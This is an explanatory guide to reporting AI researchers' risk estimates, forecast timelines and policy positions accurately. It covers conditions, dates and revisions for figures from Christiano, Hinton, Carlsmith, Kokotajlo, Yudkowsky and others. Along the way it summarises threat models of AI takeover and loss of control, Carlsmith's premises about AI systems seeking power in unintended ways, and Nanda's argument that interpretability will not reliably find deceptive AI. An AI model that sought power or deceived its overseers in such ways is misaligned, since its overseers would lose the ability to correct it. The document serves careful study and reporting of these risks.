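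Christiano explained his decision in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026). He wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it". He added, "If that happens then most people could die." Axios quoted both sentences with their conditions. A model that shortened them to "Christiano expects humanity to lose control of AI" would drop the conditions that people build superintelligence and that they do so before alignment improves. His statement that most people could die applies only if people lose control of superintelligence, and it gives no probability.

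In the last lines of the statement, he puts the "all-things-considered risk" at 4% for the coming year and 15% for the coming three years, without naming the event. Those lines appear to be a footnote to an earlier sentence, in which he warns that rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". If so, both probabilities are for loss of control, not extinction.

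The formula shows how he can expect loss of control and still put it at only 15%. Suppose "expect" means a probability of at least 50%, and that control would be lost soon after superintelligence arrived. Then he must put the chance that people build superintelligence without better alignment in the next three years at 30% or less, since 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. If control could be lost more slowly, the 30% limit no longer holds, because some of the losses would come after the three years end.

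Christiano seems to have become more worried between 2023 and 2026, even though his estimates of 22% and then 15% look like a decrease if their deadlines are ignored. In 2023 he gave 22% for a takeover at any time and a 15% chance that the relevant AI would arrive by 2030. On the same assumptions as before, that comes to about 3% for a takeover by AI that arrives by 2030. Three years later he gave 15% for a loss of control by September 2029. The two events aren't identical and the 3% is a rough calculation, but it is hard to explain a fivefold difference by wording alone. He also wrote that he "now" believes the near-term risk is meaningful.

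Four of his probability estimates are 15%: those for a takeover by human-built AI, ruining the future in some other way, the arrival of AI by 2030, and loss of control within three years.

As in 2023, he warned that he had no model that produces precise or stable estimates. His position as a director may also have affected his wording. One commenter under the statement thought it had softened his tone, while another found the tone stark compared with his earlier writing.

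### Hinton's two figures

Geoffrey Hinton gave two probabilities of existential risk within a few sentences at a June 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. He said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, "but I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". Taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he arrived at "sort of 10 to 20%".

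The first figure is his independent impression, what he would estimate from his own reasoning. The second is his all-things-considered estimate. A person can reasonably hold both. A doctor may be fairly sure of a diagnosis but become less sure after four good colleagues disagree, even if she can't find a mistake in her own reasoning.

The press almost always repeats the lower figure, as Axios, the Irish Examiner and TechSpot did. *If Anyone Builds It* instead quotes only the sentence with "more than 50 percent" and introduces it as his personal estimate. That is accurate, but readers don't learn that he prefers to give a lower number in public, or why.

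An answer with only one of the figures can be acceptable if it identifies which one. Giving both is better and hardly longer, as in "Hinton's own reasoning puts the risk above 50%, but he usually gives 10–20% out of respect for people who disagree." A model that reports "10% to over 50%" has merged two separate judgements into a range that Hinton never gave.

The distinction also matters when comparing people. Suppose one researcher's independent impression is 60% and another's is 10%. If each moves halfway towards their average of 35%, they will report 47.5% and 22.5%. Anyone who sees only the reported numbers will think they disagree half as much as they do.

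Hinton hasn't always been willing to give a figure. When asked for one in a 2023 interview, transcribed in the forum post *Geoffrey Hinton*, he answered "somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent", laughed, and said only that the outcome was "not inconceivable". A model that reported this as a range of 0–100% would be presenting a joke as an estimate.

### Ranges, conditions and missing inputs

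The encyclopedia table lists 10–90% for both Holden Karnofsky and Jan Leike, but only Leike gave that range as his own estimate. Karnofsky was criticizing other people's overconfidence about what he calls a nearcast, a scenario in which transformative AI arrives soon, and he described even this version of the question as "far from easy". His own estimate could be 15% or 70%, so the table should record that he gave none in that passage.

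Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence in 2023 and later moved to Anthropic, was responding to an interviewer who had guessed that his own p(doom) was more than 10% and less than 90%. Leike replied, "That's probably the range I would give too." The range is therefore Leike's estimate, but he adopted the interviewer's limits and said "probably". It doesn't support reporting the midpoint, 50%, as either man's estimate, and Hubinger's ">10%" has no midpoint.

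Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, gave a 50% probability of catastrophe in a post on X in October 2026. His figure is conditional on somebody creating artificial superintelligence, and it reflects his personal uncertainty. If, for illustration, he thought there was a 70% chance of superintelligence this century, his unconditional figure for a resulting catastrophe in that period would be at most 35%, but a checker shouldn't do this calculation on his behalf. Mostaque attached no such condition to his "coin toss", so the similar numbers don't show that the two men agree.

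In 2023 Yoshua Bengio told Australia's ABC News, "I got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic." ABC reported that his inputs included a 50% chance that AI reaches human-level capabilities within a decade and a greater than 50% likelihood that AI or humans would turn the technology against humanity at scale. If the second figure assumes that the first event has happened, multiplying them gives more than 25%, which is higher than his 20%.

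ABC described these as two of several inputs, so Bengio probably used at least one more. For example, if he thought there was up to an 80% chance that such an attack would end in catastrophe, the product could come to 20%. The two reported inputs don't determine that third number. Changing his estimate to 25% therefore attributes to him a view he didn't state, and it is also wrong to present 20% as the product of the two reported inputs.

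### Whether a single figure is worth having

Some writers think people should stop exchanging these numbers. Isaac King argued in a January 2024 LessWrong post, "Stop talking about p(doom)", that the term is too ambiguous. Listeners can't tell which outcomes count as doom, what period the speaker has in mind, or whether the number assumes that somebody builds AGI. On this view, giving a p(doom) mainly shows that the speaker belongs to a group that takes the risk seriously.

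If Anyone Builds It objects to single figures for another reason. One person may give a high number because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it could but won't. If most people mean the second and everyone hears the first, the resulting despair could help cause the catastrophe. The page prefers several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society. In his replies, Christiano came close to this by giving one figure that assumed realistic efforts and higher ones that assumed no effort.

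The most detailed criticism is about reliability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster could justify a number to a sceptic. Past cases don't help, because nothing similar has happened, and there is no theory to calculate from, as there is for asteroid impacts. That leaves the forecaster's judgement, and judgements differ widely. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, the median AI expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. The AI experts' upper quartile was 12%, at least a hundred times the specialists' lower quartile.

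A good track record on other questions wouldn't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A judge would therefore never detect a forecaster who habitually reports one-in-a-million chances as 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to public policy and don't object to such forecasts as an academic activity.

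Defenders of giving a number mostly accept that it is rough, but argue that words are worse. A researcher who calls the risk "high" could mean 5% or 95%, and one forum commenter pointed out that a climate scientist would use the same word about climate change. Another argued that "I'm worried about AI risk" is no less vague than a p(doom) of 50%. Some evidence suggests that cautious wording misleads. Christiano's 2019 essay "What failure looks like" gave no probability for a sudden or violent takeover, and a commenter in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* recalled that its phrasing led journalists to conclude that this risk was relatively low.

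Liron Shapira, the host of Doom Debates, agrees that arguing over 30% versus 70% would be a waste of time. He claims only that the question yields perhaps one bit of information, which is whether a guest is between 10% and 90% or far outside. More than a third of his guests don't accept that range. When Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark gave a probability above 90% and Ball gave one below 0.1%. Shapira thought this explained most of their disagreement about policy. The critics' best answer is that people can tell when a word is vague, but two people who have exchanged percentages may not notice that they are talking about different things.

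Shapira's use of the number still works despite a good deal of misreporting. Christiano's main figures from 2023 all fall between 10% and 90%, from 11% for a takeover that kills most people to 46% for a ruined future, so a model that picked the wrong one would still put him in the right group. Finer comparisons fail because the result depends on which figures the model picks. Christiano looks more worried than Hinton if his 46% is compared with Hinton's 10–20%, but less worried if his 22% is compared with Hinton's "more than 50%".

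## Dating a view and finding what replaced it

The encyclopedia table lists Shane Legg's 2011 answers under 2025. At the end of November 2026, its row for Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave about 5–50% and the date 23 May 2025, which is the day an editor looked up his question-and-answer post on LessWrong. A model that copies the row will present a view from DeepMind's first years as recent.

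### Four dates for one statement

A single view can have four dates: the day the person stated it, the day somebody published it, the day somebody else reported it, and the day a reader retrieved the page. Hubinger posted his ">10%" on 8 September 2026, CNBC reported it on 9 September, and the encyclopedia's editors retrieved CNBC's article on 15 October. The editors correctly list the estimate under 8 September, since that is when he held the view.

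Dating a statement by when it was reported can put two statements in the wrong order. The editors' table dates Christiano's 50% to 3 May 2023, when a newspaper wrote about his Bankless interview. The interview came out before his much more careful post of 27 April, but anyone who goes by the table's date will conclude that he clarified his numbers first and then went back to a round 50%.

Retrieval dates are easier to catch, because the date in the table exactly matches the "retrieved" date in the reference. Legg's date does, as do at least two others. The investor Marc Andreessen's 0% is dated June 2024, although its source, a magazine article, appeared that March, and the date for Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, is two days late. This mistake can make a date wrong by two days or by fourteen years. Nine of the table's 39 entries, including Yudkowsky's, have no date.

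When a speaker gives a deadline in relative terms, readers also need the date of the statement to work out when the deadline falls. In November 2026 the forecaster Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, wrote that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future "within 3-12 months", meaning roughly February to November 2027. thezvi reprinted the remark in *Quickly, There's No Time*. If a model repeats the phrase in June 2027 without its date, the period appears to be September 2027 to June 2028.

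### Looking for a later view

The page with the old statement is the first place to look for a newer one, because some authors add notes to their old posts. On 12 February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable AI progress was running at roughly 65% of the pace in their scenario. A July note a few lines below that bolded estimate changes the figure to about 75%.

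A note that links to a newer view can itself go out of date. AI Futures Project's January 2026 post, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, now opens with a link to an April update. The team published further updates in August and November, so a reader who stops at the April update will be about seven months behind the November one.

Checkers also need to read the comments, where forecasters sometimes correct their own statements. Under the LessWrong copy of the April update, *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), one forecaster placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. He then looked at his numbers again and wrote that this didn't accurately describe his current views, which were close to Lifland's on both milestones he discussed. He added that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". A checker who copied his first comment would be quoting a real,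 recent statement that he had already withdrawn.

The next step is to go through what the person has written since, newest first, on their blog, forum profile and X. Searching for the subject as well as the old number helps, because people often mention a change in passing. In February 2025, for example, Kokotajlo wrote, "My AGI timelines median is now in 2028 btw".

Interviews come next, followed by other people's reports, which are useful mainly for the interviews they lead to. Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a Turkish newspaper article, attributes to Kokotajlo a roughly 50% chance of superintelligence by 2029, citing an interview it doesn't name or date. The article also describes *AI 2040: Plan A*, which his team published shortly before the team's August 2026 update, so the article can't be older than that plan, but the interview might be. Until a checker finds the recording,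 they can't place this estimate in a sequence of dated ones.

The reference record then needs a start date and, if the view has changed, an end date. One later statement can supply both. In the same February 2025 message, Kokotajlo said his median had been 2027 "since 2022", so the record for 2027 can run from 2022 to February 2025, with a note that the start date comes from his own recollection. More often, the checker knows only that a person held one view in March and another in October, and should record that the view changed sometime between the two.

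If the search turns up nothing newer, the record should leave the end date blank and list the search date and the places searched. It shouldn't say that the view is unchanged, because researchers don't have to announce a change of mind, and many give a number only when an interviewer asks for one. Someone who gave 20% in 2023 and hasn't mentioned it since may still think 20%, or may have moved to 60% and told only colleagues.

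A person can also cast doubt on an old estimate without giving a new one. In September 2026 Christiano put the risk for the coming year, apparently of losing control of AI, at 4%. Two months later, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted him as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a world in which, six months on, a disaster kills very large numbers of people or somebody overthrows the government. The events differ, so this doesn't strictly contradict the 4%, but it would be rash to call 4% his current estimate, and "a reasonable chance" doesn't provide a new one. The record should list the 4% under September and quote the November remark.

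The safest way to report an old view is to give the date and use the past tense, as in "in 2023 she put it at 20%", which stays true whatever she thinks now. "She puts it at 20%" means that she still does, and "she has consistently put it at 20%" needs at least two dated statements to support it. For Legg, a model could write, "In 2011 he put it at somewhere around 5 to 50%."

### Two estimates in one abstract

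Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is a good test of whether a model reads to the end of a paragraph. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, made it public in April 2021. He splits the argument that AI will cause a catastrophe into six premises, all about the period up to 2070, and gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability, if the premises above it hold |
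|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their own situation | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Building systems that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause enormous damage | 65% |
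| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power | 40% |
| That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 0.051, so the abstract gives an overall estimate of roughly 5% by 2070. In a bracketed note directly after that figure, Carlsmith wrote in May 2022 that his estimate had gone up since he released the report and was then above 10%.

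A reader or a model could easily come away with 5% because it comes first, the whole report builds up to it, and it is the only one of the two figures explained by the six premises. People who discussed the report in its first year could only have quoted 5%, so a model has probably seen that number more often. Carlsmith also put the report on a preprint server in June 2022, so people usually cite it as a 2022 work. "Carlsmith (2022) estimates 5%" therefore dates the number to a month after he had announced a higher one.

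A more careful answer can still be wrong if it lists the six probabilities and concludes that the risk is above 10%, because those probabilities multiply to 5%. The note in the abstract gives only the new total, so a reader can't tell which premises Carlsmith had come to find more likely, and a model that supplies revised probabilities to fit that total has invented them. Doubling the third from 40% to 80% would be enough to pass 10%, and so would raising the third and the fifth from 40% to 57% each.

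The later figure, like Hubinger's, is a lower limit, and it is more than four years old. A correct answer would be that in May 2022 Carlsmith put the chance of this kind of catastrophe by 2070 above 10%, up from about 5% in April 2021.

### Kokotajlo's timelines

Timelines change more often than p(doom) estimates, and Kokotajlo has revised his in public more often than most. The table gives his medians since the start of work on *AI 2027*. Most of the entries up to January 2026 come from a list that AI Futures Project compiled, which includes a quotation for nearly every date.

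| Date | Median | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, at the start of the first draft | 2027 | AGI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | Intelligence explosion |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI |
| November 2025 | "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though" | Not named in his post; his team counts it as AGI |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Automated Coder |
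| January 2026 | December 2030 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Automated Coder |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
| August 2026 | About the end of 2028 | Superhuman AI Researcher |
| November 2026 | 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher |

The third column matters as much as the second. An intelligence explosion is a period of fast recursive self-improvement. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder as arriving when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. The team now uses "AGI" to mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Superhuman AI Researcher falls between these two milestones and arrives when a company would rather have its automated researchers and no people than the best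 human researchers and no AI.

Someone who compares only the years in two forecasts could see a change of mind that never happened. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 for one milestone and December 2030 for another. A model that found the two dates in separate articles might report that he had pushed his forecast back by a year.

Two of the entries are calculations. The April update says only that the medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI moved about a year and a half earlier, and subtracting that from December 2030 gives mid-2029. For the August entry, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

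The older entries in the team's own list need similar care. The entry for 2018 is a median of 2070, but Kokotajlo's statement at the time was a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. His colleague Lifland worked out that this "maybe means something like" 2070. The entry for November 2020 is 2030, but the quotation beside it is about the "point of no return", after which people can no longer change the outcome. That point could come before or after AGI. A model that reported either year as Kokotajlo's stated AGI median would be repeating a reconstruction, although a reasonable one by somebody who knows him well.

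The conditions behind the forecasts changed as well. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published on August 16, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. AI Futures Project also explained there that its forecasts would from now on assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it down. The forecasters hadn't been clear about this before, and only some of them had assumed it. Part of any difference between April and August could therefore come from a change in what they were forecasting. The November forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so reporting it without that condition drops a hedge.

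### Why the last known date can't be extended

His median forecast moved earlier until 2022, later from February 2025 to January 2026, and then earlier again, so no rule for guessing his current forecast from an old one would have worked in all three periods.

In January 2026, someone could have seen that the team's forecast had slipped from 2027 to December 2030 over the previous year. If they had extended that trend, they would have expected the forecast to reach late 2033 by November. If they had assumed no change, they would have expected it to stay at December 2030. On 10 November, the team actually published a forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, with a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. The opposite rule, that forecasts get shorter as AI improves, had failed throughout 2025.

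The forecasters changed their forecasts in response to evidence they hadn't expected. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project cited faster progress on coding tasks. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time for the length of task that AI can complete from five and a half months to four. The November change was mainly due to a METR report, released on the 5th, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. According to thezvi, Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the acceleration that followed his earlier forecast, and a checker can't predict a change that the forecaster himself thought so unlikely.

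The new forecast came five days after METR's report. A reference record last checked on 4 November would have been correct then and wrong a week later, which is a good reason to print the date of the last check next to the answer.

### How 2027 became everybody's forecast

For much of 2025 and 2026, journalists treated the year in the title of AI 2027 as the date that Kokotajlo, or his whole team, expected. 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when work on the scenario began, but no longer when it was published in April 2025, and it was never Lifland's. Lifland's AGI median was 2038 in January 2024, 2032 that December and 2031 at publication. By November 2025 it had moved later, to 2035.

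In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained why the team kept the date. He said nearly everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the most likely, and moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting.

The most likely year, or mode, can be well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to AGI arriving before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later years and "never". Her mode is 2027, but her median is in 2029, because the cumulative probability first passes 50% that year. If a reporter writes down the mode this year and the median next year, the forecaster will seem to have moved her estimate back two years, even though her probabilities haven't changed.

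*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the team's previous model had. AI Futures Project listed errors in the coverage that followed in January 2026, in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post. Some of these articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Most compared the old mode with the new model's results or Kokotajlo's new medians. Most also mistook the forecast on the project's website for Kokotajlo's own, although the site by default used Lifland's values, which give later dates. The authors conceded that the comparison was "tricky", since they hadn't reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently.

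The AI 2027 team had given readers other reasons to see 2027 as a prediction. The summary in Alexander's announcement, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, begins with "we think" and then describes what coding agents will be able to do in 2027. Since then the team has added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and changed the website to show Kokotajlo's values first. These changes are improvements, but anyone who opens either page today sees something different from what reporters saw. A checker therefore needs an archived copy to judge whether an article from January 2026 was careless.

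The Guardian's version quickly reached other countries. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian retelling, kept the explanation that 2027 had been a "most likely" date and that other team members expected a later one. It also quotes Kokotajlo's remark that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication, so a careful reader could tell that the headline overstated the change. The Hungarian site Qubit's *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026) omits these details. It presents 2027 as Kokotajlo's prediction and says that AI will be able to develop itself in the early 2030s "at the earliest". The forecast had been for around that time, with a good chance of an earlier date, so Qubit misreported a middle estimate as the earliest possible date.

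Both articles give 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. That date very likely came from the website's default display, which used Lifland's values. On 12 October 2026, Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, wrote that in January Kokotajlo had revised his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. Kokotajlo's median in January was actually December 2030, months later than his previous estimate of "around 2030". If 2034 did come from the website, Voss attributed Lifland's result to Kokotajlo and applied a date for superintelligence to AGI. Voss's account was also out of date, because Kokotajlo had shortened his timelines in April and again, slightly, in August.

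That article would have looked like a good source to a search-assisted model in mid-October because its headline answered the question and it was newer than anything the team had published. Sorting search results by date puts the newest page first, but that page may report an old view, so the checker has to sort by when the person stated the view.

Sceptics of the 2027 date sometimes overstated things too. In November 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the scenario, wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. Kokotajlo had said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". If the decade ends with 2029 and his median was the middle of 2030, he did think AGI was slightly more likely than not to arrive after the decade ended, but Marcus meant something much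 firmer than a nearly even bet.

The forecasts then moved back toward 2027. "Unfortunately, it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all," Kokotajlo wrote in November 2026, in a remark that Mother Jones put at the top of its article. A model that had learned "Kokotajlo expects AGI in 2027" from text written in 2024, and nothing since, would now sound up to date but give the wrong milestone, because the 2027 forecast is for automated AI research. The 35–65% for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 is the team's range, not his own number. thezvi accepts METR's evidence but does not share the forecast, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

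### Checking whether the question changed too

When two dated numbers differ, the checker still has to establish whether the person was answering the same question both times. The encyclopedia's editors list Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, at over 80%, dated December 2023. According to a note under the table, his estimate was about 20% two years earlier, which would be late 2021 if the table's date is right.

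The older figure appears nowhere else in the table, so a model that has only the column of percentages can't report the change. Neither the entry nor the note defines the event or gives a deadline. The words "up from" suggest that Hendrycks compared the two figures himself, and people who compare their own estimates usually have the same question in mind for both. On this evidence he probably did become far more worried, but the record should mark the event as "not stated" for both dates. Any answer should also date the over 80% figure to 2023, since it is now old too.

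The computer scientist Scott Aaronson looks like a similar case. His estimate is 2% in Alexander's list of March 2023 and 5–50% in the encyclopedia, from a video that the editors date to 27 October 2026, but the question may well have changed. The editors write that the new range includes "all kinds of scenarios where humans doom themselves" in which AI plays a "causal role". That could include a war that AI helped to start, or a pandemic that somebody designed with its help. Alexander's list gives the 2% without a definition.

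Aaronson's two answers are compatible if he meant something narrower in 2023, such as AI itself destroying humanity. If he meant the same thing both times, his p(doom) has risen from 2% to at least 5%, and perhaps to 50%. That rise may turn out to be real, but so far it is the reader's inference. Until a checker has read what he wrote in 2023 and listened to the video, the two figures should be kept in separate records, and the 2% should have no end date.

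## Recording positions that are not numbers

A misreported stance on a policy or a research agenda is harder to notice than a misreported number. A reader who sees both 2% and 5–50% beside Aaronson's name knows to check them, but two sentences can look alike and commit a person to very different things. The record of a stance therefore needs five more entries: what the person claims, how far the claim extends, how strongly they hold it, whether they endorse it or only describe it, and whom they are speaking for.

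Neel Nanda runs the team at Google DeepMind that works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. In May 2025 he published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He has not given up on his field, though someone who knew only the title might think he had.

| Field | Entry for Nanda's post |
|---|---|
| Claim | Researchers won't find highly reliable ways to check whether a superintelligent system is safe |
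| Scope | Superintelligence and current research approaches, with interpretability or any other method. Weaker systems and breakthroughs made with the help of AI are outside it |
| Strength | "I think". He is "not that confident" in the stronger claim that human researchers will never make interpretability truly reliable |
| Endorses or describes | Endorses |
| Speaks for | Himself. A disclaimer says the views aren't his employer's |

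### Whose view a sentence expresses

Nanda's post includes the statement "we must rely on interpretability to truly know if an AI is aligned" near the top, but he doesn't believe it. He introduces it with "Therefore, goes the argument", and in the next paragraph he explains why he thinks the argument is unfair to other methods. A search tool that cuts documents into short passages could return the statement without those introductory words or the explanation. Before recording a view, a checker should read the paragraphs before and after it and look for phrases such as "some people argue".

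Nanda originally wrote his post to refute the idea that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI, which he attributed to Dario Amodei's essay "The Urgency of Interpretability". He later added a note admitting that this was "a stronger claim than Dario's post explicitly makes", and his post now cites the essay for the weaker claim that interpretability is a realistic path to reliable safeguards. Amodei hedges at least some of his hopes, writing that if people could look inside models, they "might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. A language model would misreport the essay if it changed "a path" to "the only path", which attributes a new view to Amodei, or if it dropped his "might".

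A signature on an open letter shows that someone supported its request, though they may have wanted much more, and a missing signature doesn't show opposition. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and Yudkowsky replied in *Time* magazine that six months was far too short. The LessWrong user who posted extracts from his article, in the post *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, agreed with most of it but still planned to sign the letter. The user thought it was fine to sign letters that "aren't exactly the thing you want", and equally fine to argue for a better letter without signing this one, as Yudkowsky had done.

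Holden Karnofsky's position on pausing AI development has two parts, and a summary can easily omit one. In *We're Not Ready* he wrote, "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now", but immediately added that it isn't up to him and that he was more uncertain about whether a "partial pause" would be good. An answer that says only that he supports a pause, or only that he has doubts about one, is incomplete. An accurate answer says that he would choose a worldwide pause but is unsure about a partial one.

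The last field records whom the person speaks for, which can change from one statement to the next. Nanda's May 2025 post was personal, but in a talk that December he described his team's thinking. A model can attribute the views in the talk to the team, but neither statement is Google DeepMind's official position.

### A researcher who declines to give a number

The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls assigning a single p(doom) "defeatist". The encyclopedia table nevertheless lists Yudkowsky at over 95%, and his row has no reference of its own. By elimination, the figure relies on one of two 2023 press articles, in Fast Company and the New York Times, that the editors cite for several people. A checker would therefore have to find out where the journalist got the figure.

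Other people have attributed other figures to Yudkowsky. Alexander gives ">90%", a commenter under the LessWrong extracts gives "50%+" for Yudkowsky and those who agree with him, and Hinton said in a video that Yudkowsky was 99.999% confident. The book's website rejects Hinton's figure, saying that "five nines would constitute an insane degree of confidence". That doesn't confirm the 95% figure, and none of the four figures comes with a quotation from Yudkowsky.

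Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time*, "If we go ahead on this everyone will die". Soon afterwards he explained on Twitter that he didn't expect governments to adopt the policy he had proposed, and wrote, "I expect that we all die." Readers are right to infer that he thinks doom is very likely, but wrong to attribute a particular number to him.

A correct answer should include Yudkowsky's refusal to give a single figure, his reason, and what he does claim. For example, "Yudkowsky objects to giving a single p(doom), because the risk depends on how society responds. He argues that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, everyone will die, and in 2023 he wrote that he expected this to happen. Some lists put him above 95%, but that figure comes from other people." A shorter answer could leave out the last sentence. "Yudkowsky's p(doom) is over 95%" should fail until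 a checker finds him saying so. "Yudkowsky hasn't said how likely he thinks a catastrophe is" should also fail, because it treats his refusal to give a number as having no opinion.

### A policy reported without its conditions

The same *Time* article contains Yudkowsky's most misquoted position. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would make agreements to stop the work from moving elsewhere and would track every GPU, the type of chip used to train AI. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreements was building a large GPU cluster, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

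He also wrote that diplomacy should make preventing extinction by AI "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that allied nuclear countries should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

Vice's blunt headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, has some basis in the first of those two statements, but Yudkowsky was comparing nuclear war with the extinction he expects advanced AI to cause. The text below the headline is less accurate. Vice wrote there that he wants the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology", which he had not proposed. The same sentence correctly mentions airstrikes on GPU clusters, but omits the international agreement and the country that stays outside it. Futurism quoted Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes in full, but its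 article's web address contains only the words "ai-expert-bomb-datacenters". A model given a list of search results may read the address without opening the article.

Yudkowsky responded on Twitter to the reading that his article called for using nuclear weapons first. He meant that governments should destroy the datacenter even if the country building it had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He wanted the allies to accept the risk that the other country would start a nuclear exchange. He said that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first "continues to make sense to me", and that anyone who hadn't been told otherwise would read the article correctly.

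A LessWrong user who shared this correction doubted the last point, because some of the forum's own readers seemed to have got the wrong impression from a quick read. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's post of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* had to guess what the phrase about nuclear risk meant. Another pointed out that the article called for policies under which governments might strike in certain circumstances, not for a strike now, and the first commenter edited the remark. The mistake is understandable, because the article doesn't specify who would fire first. But no sentence in it proposes using nuclear weapons, so a model that attributes that proposal to Yudkowsky has invented a view.

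He restated the policy in spring 2026, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, and filled in the missing steps. He wrote that if North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored datacenter, other countries should first warn it to shut the datacenter down, and should destroy the datacenter with conventional weapons only if diplomacy failed. He also said that "bombing datacenters" and "nuking datacenters", which people attribute to him, are fabricated quotes.

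The first complaint is valid for a direct quotation, since he never used those words, but a paraphrase doesn't have to repeat his words. "Yudkowsky thinks governments should be ready to bomb a datacenter that defies an international ban" is a fair summary of what he wrote in both years. "Yudkowsky wants to bomb datacenters" leaves out the conditions and the fact that governments would do the bombing.

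That second omission could do harm, because someone who reads only that he wants to bomb datacenters could think he approves of attacks that he condemns. He wrote the 2026 essay after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The essay argues at length against violence by individuals, partly because stopping one person or company wouldn't stop AI.

### Changed views on research agendas

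When a researcher changes their mind about an agenda, the record should give the old position, the new one in the researcher's own words, and what stayed the same. Summaries omit the last of these most often, which makes a partial change sound like a complete reversal.

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and even the only one. In the May 2025 post he wrote that he now disagreed with both. He suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome, so a method could fall short of his standard and still be very useful. He wrote, "Should we give up on interpretability? No!" and recommended it as one layer in a set of imperfect defences.

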